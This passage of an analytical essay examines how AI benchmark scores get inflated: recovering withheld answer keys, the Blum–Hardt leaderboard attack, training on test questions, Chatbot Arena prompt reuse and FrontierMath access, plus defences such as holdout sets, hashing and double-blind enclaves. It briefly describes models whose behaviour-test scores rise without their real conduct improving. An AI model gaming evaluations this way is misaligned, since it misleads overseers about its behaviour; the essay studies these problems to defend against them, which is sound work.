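Once a labeled collection exists, retrieval can require fewer model responses than self-training. Two passes through 1,000 tasks, with 16 attempts at each, require 32,000 responses, compared with 153,600 for the majority-vote training that Zuo and colleagues ran on AIME 2024. But if each of 30 problems had its own 1,000-task curriculum, training would require 960,000 responses. Simonds and Yoshiyama's method also trains separately for every question, so the computation it needs grows with the length of the test.

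Small puzzle models can be very cheap. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained one from scratch in an hour and a half on a single graphics card. The model learned from the training puzzles and from the evaluation puzzles with their test answers hidden. It scored 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.20 per task. Frieder's much stronger 2026 system ran for up to twelve hours on four modest processors.

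## Obtaining the withheld answers by other means

A developer who has the test questions may be able to find the answers, even if no program can check them. The resulting list of answers, called a recovered key, probably contains some mistakes. Training on it works the same way as training on a leaked answer sheet, and organisers can't prevent it by keeping their own labels secret.

### Four ways to recover a key

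The cheapest way to obtain the answers is usually to have a stronger AI system produce them. A company testing a small model often has a larger one. It can also give either model far more computation than the test allows, by letting it reason longer, use software tools, or answer each question many times and take its most common answer as the key.

In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B attempt each question on six mathematics and science benchmarks up to 64 times. On average, it solved 86% of a benchmark's questions at least once. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the smaller models they later trained, averaged 27%. A developer without the labels would recover less than 86% of the answers, because it couldn't always tell which attempt was right. On GPQA-Diamond, which has four options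 per question, even random guessing would almost always hit the right answer within 64 attempts.

Human experts may be able to answer questions that no available model can. Suppose an expert charges $100 an hour and needs three hours per question. An answer key for 300 questions would then cost $90,000, which is a lot for a university group but little for a company that spends millions on training a model.

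A developer may also find the answers where the organisers found the questions, such as in a published exam or on a public website. In 2020 the contest site Kaggle disqualified the winning team in a $10,000 pet adoption contest for fraudulently obtaining test data. Slashdot's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal* reports that the team had scraped a pet adoption website.

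Finally, a server that scores submissions gives away some information about the key with every score it reports.

### What a recovered key is worth

Three numbers determine roughly how much a recovered key can raise a score. Let s be the score of the model without the key, q the share of questions on which the key is right, and r the share on which the trained model reproduces the key's answer instead of working out its own. The trained model then scores about

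rq + (1 − r)s

If s = 40%, q = 70% and r = 0.5, this is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40% = 55%. Subtracting s gives the inflation,

r(q − s)

which is 15 points in this example.

The inflation is largest on tests where strong systems can solve many questions that the tested model can't. If the model scores 20% and a stronger system scores 95%, the same r of 0.5 adds 37.5 points. If they score 2% and 5%, it adds 1.5 points. A key that is only as accurate as the model (q = s) adds nothing, because it introduces as many errors as it corrects, and a less accurate key lowers the score.

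The formula assumes that the model is equally likely to reproduce the key's answer to a question whether or not that answer is right, and whether or not the model could have answered the question by itself. It also assumes that training on the key does not change the model's ability on the remaining questions.

If the independence assumption fails, the gain can be smaller or larger than it predicts. For example, a model might be able to answer 40 of 100 questions, with an answer key that is right on those 40 and on 30 others. If the model reproduces the key on the 40 questions it can answer and on 10 of the other 30, it scores 50%, a gain of 10 points instead of the 15 predicted under independence. If it instead reproduces the key on 50 of the 60 questions it couldn't answer, about 25 of those answers are right. Together with the original 40, that gives a score of about 65%, a gain of about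 25 points.

### Leaks through the scoring server

Suppose a test has n yes-or-no questions and a server reports the exact score of every submission. A contestant can submit a list of answers, change one answer and submit again. The score rises if the new answer is right and falls if the old one was. By repeating this for each question, the contestant can get the whole answer key in n + 1 submissions without reading any of the questions.

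Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that raises the score with far fewer submissions:

1. Submit k lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each question, choose the most common answer among the lists that remain.

By chance, each random list gets slightly more or slightly fewer than half the answers right. The lists that remain are all on the lucky side, and the vote combines their small advantages. Blum and Hardt prove that the gain grows at least in proportion to √(k/n). A normal approximation puts the expected score at about

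Φ(0.56 √(k/n))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With 4,000 questions and 400 submissions, this gives 57%. With only 400 questions, the same number of submissions gives 71%.

None of this gain carries over to other questions. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, the server used 4,000 of 12,000 labels to compute its scores. The final list did no better than chance on the other 8,000.

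Limits on submissions help because each score gives little information about the answers. On the 4,000-question test, reducing the limit from 400 submissions to 25 cuts the gain from 7 points to less than 2. But the limit has to be strict, since halving the number of submissions reduces the gain by only about 30%. Small tests need especially strict limits because 40 submissions to a 400-question test produce the same gain as 400 submissions to a 4,000-question test.

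A contestant with several accounts can get around a limit on submissions per account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that, even with the safeguard Blum and Hardt propose, the amount of test data must grow roughly in proportion to the number of accounts to keep the error within a given bound.

Rounding the scores is less effective. The attack still works if each reported score is off by as much as 1/√n, or 1.6 points on a test of 4,000 questions. Kaggle rounded to 0.001 of a point, which makes no practical difference.

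Blum and Hardt's own safeguard, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise, it repeats the previous best. Each success makes the next one less likely, so only about log k of k random lists reveal anything, and the bias from this attack grows with √(log k) instead of √k. For contestants who may use any strategy, Blum and Hardt prove that the error is at most on the order of

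(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

This safeguard has little effect on honest contestants. When Blum and Hardt applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest with 200 teams, the rankings hardly changed. However, *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) presents a new attack and a newer algorithm that withstands it better than earlier ones.

The strongest protection is to rank contestants on questions whose scores the server has never reported, as *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) recommends. Kaggle already did this by basing its final rankings on a different part of the test set from the one used for the public leaderboard.

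Random lists are useless when the answer can be any number or phrase, because almost every guess is wrong. But a developer that has two candidate answers for each question, perhaps from two different models, can use the same attack on the scoring server to choose between them and so improve a partly recovered answer key.

### Training on answered test questions

Some experiments train models on test questions with mostly or entirely correct answers. The resulting score gains are roughly the most a developer could get from the same kind of training on a recovered answer key. Wang and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 15,000 ordinary reasoning examples. They trained another on 10,000 such examples plus three copies of every question on the six benchmarks, with answers. QwQ-32B wrote the solutions, and the researchers used the true labels to pick a correct solution whenever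 there was one.

The average score was 42.47% for the first copy and 53.27% for the second. The table shows the scores in percent and the r that would produce each gain according to the formula.

| Benchmark | Ordinary examples only | With benchmark questions | Key (solved within 64 attempts) | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OlympiadBench | 50.8 | 58.5 | 80.6 | 0.26 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 41.7 | 59.1 | 92.4 | 0.34 |
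| AIME 2025 | 21.7 | 40.0 | 93.3 | 0.26 |
| AIME 2024 | 29.2 | 40.0 | 93.3 | 0.17 |
| Minerva Math | 34.0 | 44.5 | 56.6 | 0.46 |
| AMC 2023 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 100.0 | 0.00 |
| Average | 42.5 | 53.3 | 86.1 | 0.25 |

On average, the model scored as if it had reproduced the key on only a quarter of the questions, even though it had trained on three copies of each. These estimates are rough because QwQ's solutions may also have improved the model's general reasoning, and three of the six tests have 40 questions or fewer.

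Training on many more ordinary examples helped more. A version trained on 1.2 million of them averaged 61.18%, although the version with the benchmark questions still scored higher on GPQA-Diamond and Minerva Math.

The effect also depends on the training method. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on ordinary examples plus a random half of each benchmark's questions and answers, its average score was 8.8 points higher than with ordinary examples alone. Adding the same questions to a short round of reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers, had no clear effect. The Qwen model averaged 39.7% with them and 40.5% without, while a Llama model averaged 37.6% with and 35.4% without.

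Outsiders would struggle to detect such training. The best of ten detectors could initially tell a question the model had trained on from one it hadn't in 89% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy fell to 80% after 64 steps of reinforcement learning on unrelated problems, and to 72% after 156 steps. Much of the inflation remained. After 64 steps, the model still averaged 5 points more than one given the same training without the benchmark questions.

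In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) describe a family of French-English models of the same name. The "Pepper" versions had ordinary training. For the "Garlic" versions, the researchers deliberately added test sets with their answers to the last stage of pretraining. The table gives average scores in percent with five solved examples in each prompt. The set of benchmarks differs somewhat between model sizes. In the last column, q is 100% because the answers were the official ones.

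| Parameters | Pepper | Garlic | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 58.2 | 58.6 | 0.01 |
| 8 billion | 67.1 | 70.1 | 0.09 |
| 24 billion | 65.9 | 81.1 | 0.45 |

Larger models apparently retain far more of the answers. The 8-billion-parameter model gained 3 points. It would have gained 5, but its score on one French test dropped sharply for no obvious reason.

None of the models came close to perfect recall. Godey and colleagues suggest that the ordinary text in the training data kept the models from simply memorising the tests. The 8-billion-parameter model needed a mix with 16% test data to match the average of Qwen2-7B, a strong model of similar size. When test data made up more than 75% of the mix, the models did memorise the questions, but their scores could drop sharply if a prompt's wording differed slightly from the training version. Heavy training on test data also made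 the models' writing somewhat less coherent and original.

Some of the improvement extended to tests that Godey and colleagues had left out of the training data. On CareQA, a set of healthcare questions, the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 39.4% to about 55%, although it changed little on two of the other three unseen tests. One likely reason for the gain is that the model got better at answering multiple-choice questions.

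Scores on MMLU support this explanation. Without solved examples in the prompt, the Pepper model scored 43.4% and the Garlic model 62.1%. Adding five solved examples raised Pepper to 52.0%, nearly half the way to Garlic's score. So even when a model trains on the true answers, part of its gain may come from learning the form of the test.

### Chatbot Arena prompts

Chatbot Arena users vote for whichever of two responses they prefer, so there is no answer key to withhold. A company that collects the prompts can still use a stronger model or human writers to produce good responses, then train on those.

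Singh and colleagues point out that companies that serve their own models receive every prompt sent to those models, but a developer whose model runs on someone else's servers can request only 20% of the data involving it. Testing several versions at once also brings in more prompts. When Cohere, where eight of the paper's 13 authors work, went from one version to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

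Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting near copies. If a similar share of January's prompts were repeats, a model that won half its comparisons could raise its win rate by at most about 4 percentage points by winning all the repeated ones. A larger gain would have to come from getting better at this kind of prompt.

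The gain was much larger in their training experiment, where Arena data raised the win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on about 166,000 examples and measured its win rate against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with GPT-4o as the judge. Most of the gain came with the first 30% of Arena data, which brought the win rate to 42.7%. The MMLU score was 66.5% without Arena data and slightly lower with it.

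It is not clear how much of this gain came from the prompts, because the model also trained on responses. The paper's main text describes the Arena data only as "samples from Arena battles". Each battle includes responses from two models, but the main text doesn't specify whether the training responses came from the battles or which models wrote them. If models much stronger than the one being trained wrote them, the responses could have improved its writing on many other prompts as well. A fairer test of the prompts would use responses from the same model for both the Arena and the non-Arena data.

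LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, objected to the paper's claim of a 112% relative gain in win rate. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge and no human votes, so the experiment doesn't show a gain on Chatbot Arena itself. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its results have a 98.6% correlation with human preference rankings on Chatbot Arena. That makes some gain on Chatbot Arena likely, but LMArena's objection to the size of the claimed gain is fair, because a correlation across existing models doesn't show that a model trained on Arena data would gain equally with human voters.

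The dispute also concerned companies that test several versions privately and release only the best. This is a form of leakage through scores, because part of the winning version's lead is luck. When Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, the copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. According to The Decoder, LMArena disputes that submitting several versions automatically gives an advantage. LMArena also said that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. The software developer Simon Willison replied that this does not address the main problem, since a company can still use the scores to choose which version to release.

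### Tests whose right answer is obvious

Some tests measure how a model behaves rather than what it knows, and the desired answer is obvious from the question. For example, a model should refuse to help a user make a weapon, and it should report a mistake it discovers in its own earlier work. Anyone who reads such questions can write the answer key, so q is close to 100% and the inflation is about r(1 − s). If r is 0.5, a model that behaves well in 80% of cases would score 90%. Withholding the answers doesn't protect these tests, so the only way to prevent the inflation is to hide the questions.

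Adding harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones makes a refusal test harder for a model that refuses everything, but a person can usually still tell the two kinds apart. Withholding the labels offers some protection only in borderline cases, where reasonable people might disagree with the organisers.

A developer can produce a misleading score without having the exact questions. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested how older Claude models behave in fictional ethical dilemmas. Training directly on similar dilemmas improved the test score but not the results of separate audits of the models' behaviour. Training a model instead to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma.

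Matched unseen questions might not reveal this problem. The training cases only resembled the test, so a model trained on them could do equally well on new questions of the same kind, and its test-specific gain would then be zero. To find out whether the model behaves better in general, an evaluator has to test it in situations that differ from both the training cases and the original test.

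## Benchmarks that share questions and withhold answers

FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred unpublished problems that professional mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to ones for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has had different access to different parts of it. Comparing its models' scores on those parts can't reliably show how much each kind of access raises scores, because the parts are too small and may differ in difficulty.

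### Who has seen what

OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI has the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set, planned at 50 problems, for which it receives only the problems. Epoch AI may test any model on the benchmark and publish the result, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, and received it shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known that OpenAI was involved.

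An Epoch AI employee later said that the two organisations had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the material. Outsiders can't check whether a company keeps such a promise, and the promise covers only training. A company that has the problems and solutions can still score each new version of a model on them and release the highest-scoring one. Suppose it tests ten equally good versions on 237 problems, and any two versions get different results on 20% of them. The highest-scoring version will score about 3 points above its true level by luck. A holdout set guards against this because the company can't score its own models on problems whose solutions it doesn't have.

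OpenAI has run its own FrontierMath tests, including for o3. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes that Epoch AI took no part in them, and suggests that OpenAI's results may differ from Epoch AI's because OpenAI used better tools, more computing power or a different subset of the problems.

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the access terms in exact numbers, along with separate scores for GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* does the same for the earlier GPT-5.2 Pro on Tier 4. The table leaves out the 12 public problems.

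| Part | What OpenAI had | Problems | GPT-5.2 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | problems and solutions | 237 | not given | 52% |
| Tiers 1–3 | problems only | 53 | not given | 42% |
| Tier 4 | problems and solutions | 28 | 18% | 25% |
| Tier 4 | neither | 20 | 50% | 55% |

### What the gaps measure

On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro did 10 points better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. The standard error of that gap is

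√(0.52 × 0.48/237 + 0.42 × 0.58/53) = 0.075

or 7.5 points, so the 95% range runs from about −5 to +25 points. The data are compatible with no effect and with a very large one. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 53 held-out problems.

Tier 4 has a gap of 30 points in the opposite direction. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 7 of the 28 problems that OpenAI had and 11 of the 20 that it didn't have. With so few problems, an exact test is more reliable than a standard error. By that test, chance alone would split 18 solved problems between the two groups at least this unevenly about 7% of the time. For GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved 5 of the 28 and 10 of the 20, the figure is about 3%. The two results are not independent, since both models attempted the same problems.

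Access to the solutions is unlikely to have lowered the model's score on the other 28 problems, so the 20 held-out problems are probably easier. Epoch AI correctly described GPT-5.2 Pro's result as "no evidence of over-fitting", but the result isn't good evidence against over-fitting either. If the held-out problems were easy enough for any model to score 40 points higher on them than on the others, a gap of only 30 points would mean that access had added 10 points to the score on the others.

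Neither comparison isolates the effect of seeing questions alone. In Tiers 1–3, OpenAI had all the questions, so the gap measures what the solutions add. In Tier 4, it had both the question and the solution for each problem, or neither, so the gap combines their effects. Isolating the effect of the questions would require comparing problems that OpenAI had without solutions with problems it didn't have at all. FrontierMath has 53 of the first kind and 20 of the second, but they belong to different tiers and so differ in difficulty by design.

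### Using other companies' models to control for difficulty

Models from companies without access can show how much of a gap comes from difficulty. Suppose a rival's model solves 20% of the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had and 55% of the 20 held-out ones. The effect of OpenAI's access is then

(25 − 55) − (20 − 55) = +5 points

The rival's gap of −35 points estimates the difference in difficulty, and GPT-5.4 Pro's gap is 5 points smaller. The rival's scores here are invented. Epoch AI's posts on GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro give separate scores only for OpenAI's models.

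This method assumes the held-out problems are easier by the same amount for both models. That may be false if, for example, the held-out set contains more geometry and the rival is weak at it. The models should also have similar overall scores, because a model that solves nearly everything has a small gap however much the two sets differ in difficulty.

The control removes a bias but adds little precision. If the two models get different results on 20% of the problems, the 95% range with the control is about ±13 points on Tiers 1–3 (±15 without it) and ±26 points on Tier 4. Averaging over several rival models would narrow the range somewhat, but the small number of held-out problems still limits precision.

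A good control would be a model whose developer can't have received the problems. Epoch AI came close to this with DeepSeek-V3.2, whose parameters are public. Citing data security, it ran the model on the servers of another company, Fireworks. Because of technical errors, it had to use a random sample of 100 problems from Tiers 1–3, which would contain only about 18 held-out ones.

### Version 2 and current scores

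Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath on June 12, 2026, after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Eight months earlier, its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* had assumed an error rate of 10% and called that conservative. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1–3, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4. This left 295 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4, including the public ones. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark.

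The errors make the older comparisons even less reliable. If flawed problems were more common in one group, errors in the answer key caused part of the gap between the groups. The corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

Wrong answers in an answer key can also help detect whether a model was trained on it. A model that has memorised the key may repeat a wrong answer that it would seldom reach by solving the problem itself. Epoch AI could count how often each company's models gave the old, incorrect answers to problems it has since corrected. The test isn't conclusive, because a model can make the same mistake as the problem's author. It also wouldn't detect training on the questions alone.

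By September 2026, the strongest models had solved nearly all of Tier 4. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports the following scores on version 2. The last column converts each score to the number of problems solved, assuming that the tests used the 41 private problems.

| Model | Score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 34 |
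| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% | 30 |

Fable 5.1 solved 36 problems even though its developer, Anthropic, has no agreement giving it access to the problems or solutions. Strong models evidently don't need special access to solve most of Tier 4. Astra's lead of four problems could be due to chance. Even if Astra solved every problem that Fable 5.1 did and four more, an exact test gives a p-value of 0.125. Separate scores for exposed and held-out problems are also no longer useful for a model like Astra, because with only one problem unsolved, the two scores can't differ much.

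Epoch AI has since turned to unsolved problems. Its *AI in math* describes FrontierMath Erdős, 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that AI systems must prove or disprove within a fixed budget. The problems are written in Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. According to its *FrontierMath*, Epoch AI sells access to the programs that check solutions to another set of open problems and promises not to give any buyer exclusive access.

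Open problems have no answer key to leak, but developers can still prepare for them. A company could spend a thousand times the official budget on one of the 68 problems, train its model on the proof it finds, and then have the model reproduce the proof within the budget. Although the proof would be a real achievement, the score would exaggerate what the model can do on a new problem with that budget.

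### Other benchmarks that withhold answers

Several other well-known tests publish their questions but withhold some or all of the answers. GAIA, a test of AI assistants, came out in 2023 with 466 questions, and the answers to 300 of them were withheld for a leaderboard. MMMU, a college-level test that combines text and images, had about 10,500 test questions without public answers. CritPt does the same with research problems in physics. All AI developers can see these questions, so none has the exclusive advantage that OpenAI has with FrontierMath. But inflation is also harder to detect, because there are no questions that only some developers have seen.

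How well the secrecy works depends on the type of answer. Many GAIA questions have short factual answers that a person can look up, so a developer could recover much of the key by paying people to do so. First Proof, a set of ten research questions that mathematicians released in February 2026, kept its answers encrypted only briefly. This protected attempts made before the answers came out, and the set was never meant to be a lasting benchmark.

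Withholding a solution doesn't guarantee that it is secret, because developers may find an answer in print that the organisers didn't know existed. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a FrontierMath Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. This was legitimate, since FrontierMath allows web search. Epoch AI reports that the problem's author hadn't known about the preprint.

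Some organisers hide the questions too. The US standards agency NIST keeps the data for its face recognition tests secret during the evaluation and often afterwards, and the company Scale AI runs a set of private leaderboards called SEAL. Truong, Wang and colleagues discuss both in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* Secrecy makes tests harder to trust, since outsiders can't check whether the questions are good or whether they favour a paying client. Truong and colleagues therefore recommend that organisers hide the questions and answers but publish what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. The SAT, an American college entrance exam, already works this way.

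### Questions sent through a company's interface

Truong and colleagues point out that AI tests are harder to protect than exams for people because the questions are sent to a company's servers. The company can log every question in full, whereas a student remembers a few at most. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* found that researchers have sent millions of benchmark items to OpenAI in a form the company could use for training.

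FrontierMath has the same weakness. For *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a comparison of three models, Epoch AI entered the 48 private problems by hand into the web apps of OpenAI, Google and xAI. It later tested GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website and ran one version of GPT-5.4 ten extra times on Tier 4. OpenAI's servers must therefore have received the 20 problems that Epoch AI holds out many times. If OpenAI kept them, it has the questions without the official solutions. Nothing indicates that OpenAI trained on them.

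Some evaluators respond by keeping their best questions away from such models. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, cite this risk as the reason o3 was tested only on the semi-private ARC-AGI puzzles and not the fully hidden ones. They call the underlying conflict a problem of mutual privacy. The evaluator needs access to a model that the company wants to protect, but testing it means sending the company's computers questions that the evaluator wants to protect. They argue that most earlier work on access for evaluators dealt only with the company's side.

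No-retention agreements like those ARC Prize uses reduce the risk, and OpenAI offers them to eligible customers for GPT-6 Astra. The evaluator still has to trust the company to honor the agreement.

### Do private benchmarks stay useful for longer?

If exposure to the questions were the main reason why benchmarks wear out, hidden ones should last longer. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tested this idea on 60 text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models. For each one, they took the highest score, s₁, and the fifth highest, s₅, and calculated

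S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. S is close to 1 when the leading models are nearly tied and close to 0 when they are far apart. Akhtar and colleagues classed saturation as high or very high when S was at least 0.7, as it was in 29 of the 60 benchmarks. They found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks and advise organisers not to rely on private test sets alone.

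The comparison has very little statistical power because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. If none of the four had been saturated, an exact test on the counts would still have given a p-value of 0.11. So the study would probably have missed even a strong protective effect.

The index also measures saturation rather than inflation. Even a hidden benchmark saturates when several companies' models learn to solve it, and inflation can make a benchmark look less saturated. If OpenAI's access to FrontierMath raised only its own score, the gap between the first and fifth models might widen, which would lower S. If all companies had the questions and gained equally, the gap might not change.

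The results also depend on a choice in the formula. Because benchmarks vary widely in size, Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error as if a test with n questions had only √n. For example, a 400-question test is treated as having 20 questions. If the top model scores 90% and the fifth scores 86%, S is 0.86, which counts as high saturation. Using all 400 questions lowers S to 0.05, which counts as low. When the researchers recalculated S with the full question counts for the whole collection, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same, but only 18% of them remained in the same category.

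Age and size predicted saturation better than secrecy did. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, though this trend was not statistically significant by itself. Larger benchmarks tended to be less saturated, partly because the index depends on the standard error, which shrinks as the number of questions grows.

### Matched unseen questions

Scoring a model on matched unseen questions is the most direct safeguard, but it works only if the two sets really are equally difficult.

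The safest way to match the shared and held-out questions is to write them all first and split them at random before sharing any. FrontierMath apparently didn't do this for Tiers 1–3, because OpenAI already had the other problems while Epoch AI was still completing the holdout set.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the usual 5% significance level, each set needs about

n = 2p(1 − p)(1.96 + 0.84)²/d²

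questions, where p is the model's accuracy. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and the 80% chance.

| Difference to detect | Questions per set at 50% accuracy | Questions per set at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 390 | 140 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 560 |
| 1 point | 39,200 | 14,100 |

If a new research-level problem costs $1,000 to write and check, a second set large enough to detect a difference of 10 points costs $390,000, and one large enough to detect 5 points costs about $1.6 million. Having the model attempt each question several times is a cheaper way to gain precision. If, as Miller assumes, the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, four attempts per question halve the numbers in the table.

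New questions can't fully make up for a small original test. With 237 exposed problems and one attempt at each, an evaluator would need about 1,130 new problems to detect a 10-point difference, and no number would be enough to detect a 5-point difference. With the actual 237 and 53 problems in FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3, an evaluator could reliably detect only a difference of about 21 points or more. In Tier 4, the difference would have to be about 41 points.

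Very large effects can be detected with far fewer questions. Truong and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 solved all of 10 older programming problems from the contest site Codeforces and none of 10 recent ones. A split this extreme would occur by chance about once in 92,000 cases. Solutions to the older problems were probably online too, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the questions alone.

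### New questions for every test

Organisers can also write new questions for each round of testing and never reuse them. The developer then can't train on the questions beforehand, and it no longer matters what the company logs. This also protects tests of behaviour, where the right answer is often obvious from the question. A developer can still train on older rounds, which will raise the score if the new questions closely resemble the old ones.

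Organisers have to pay for new questions every round. At $300 per question, a 500-question test costs $150,000, and four rounds a year cost $600,000. Scores from different rounds are also hard to compare because one set of questions may be harder than another. Organisers can adjust for this by running older models on each new set, as long as those models remain available.

OpenAI did something similar when it tested GPT-6 Astra's ability to exploit software flaws. It was concerned that exposure to older flaws might have affected scores on a test called ExploitBench, so it built a new version using flaws from the previous three months.

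| Model | Original ExploitBench | June–August 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |

The drops of 61 and 73 points may reflect inflated scores on the original version, newer flaws that are harder to exploit, or both. Separating these explanations would require a model that has seen neither set. The new version is still useful for comparing models. Its results confirmed that Astra is well ahead of its predecessor, and it left room for improvement that the original no longer had.

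### Hashed answers

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes publishing a hash of each answer instead of the answer itself. A hash function turns any text into a string of characters that nobody can convert back into the text, so the answers stay hidden. A developer hashes its model's answer, and if the result matches the published hash, the answer is right. The organisers don't need to run a scoring server.

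Bricman designed the method for dangerous subjects such as biological weapons, where a published answer key would be harmful. Experts write questions, hash their own answers, and then attempt each other's questions. An auditor compares the hashes and keeps only the questions on which enough experts gave the same answer, without ever learning the answers.

An answer must have exactly one possible wording, because changing a single character produces a completely different hash. It must also be hard to guess, since anyone can solve a yes-or-no question by hashing both answers and seeing which one matches. To slow down guessing, Bricman suggests a hash function that takes about a minute per guess on one processor core. Bricman also adds the question to each answer before hashing, so that work on one question can't be reused for another.

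This offers little protection against a large AI company. If a contest has 30 problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, trying every answer at one minute per guess takes 30,000 minutes on one core, or half an hour on 1,000 cores. For questions with free-form answers, the company can have its model propose candidates. Testing 64 candidates for each of 300 questions would take about 20 minutes on 1,000 cores. Bricman acknowledges that a model with many attempts can find answers it rarely gives on the first try.

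Publishing hashed answers can allow more inflation than keeping the answers private, because every developer can then check with certainty whether a guess is correct. Organisers who only want to prove that they haven't altered the key can hash the whole key together with a long secret string. Nobody can test guesses against that hash until the organisers reveal the string.

### Disclosure

Developers could state whether they have trained on a benchmark's questions. Dubey considers this worth knowing even when the test-specific gain is zero. To make the statement useful, developers would name the training method, because some methods raise scores far more than others. They would also report the model's score before this training and whether they used the benchmark to choose between versions of the model.

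Disclosure takes almost no effort, but it works only if developers know what is in their training data and report it honestly. Detection methods are too weak to catch most false statements. Disclosure also can't correct a score, because a reader who learns that a company trained on the questions still doesn't know how many points to subtract.

Organisers should also disclose who has access to their questions. Readers could not interpret OpenAI's FrontierMath scores properly until they knew which problems the company had. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, has promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they take part, and it now publishes a conflict-of-interest statement alongside the benchmark.

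### Double-blind evaluation

In August 2026, Google DeepMind and several partners tested a way to evaluate a model without revealing the questions to the company. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes it as the first such test of a proprietary, frontier-class model. The test used a secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer that keeps data private even from the machine's owner.

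OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The evaluators could not see the model's parameters, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses. AVERI, an organisation that audits AI systems, used unreleased prompts from the benchmarking consortium MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. PySyft, software made by the nonprofit OpenMined, coordinated the process. Each side submitted its confidential material and code for approval, and the approved code then ran inside enclaves on Google's cloud service.

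Enclaves close the gap that contracts leave. A question set that passes only through enclaves stays fully hidden no matter how often evaluators use it, so a costly set of matched questions could be used for years. The benefit is greatest for behaviour tests and small expert-written sets, which are easy to exploit or expensive to replace. Repeated testing would still reveal something if the company learned its exact score each time, so organisers would also need to limit this feedback.

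An enclave can't protect questions that have already leaked, including FrontierMath's exposed problems and any question that an evaluator previously sent through an ordinary interface. The evaluator also needs proof that the model in the enclave is the one the public uses. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a company could otherwise submit one version for testing and sell another.

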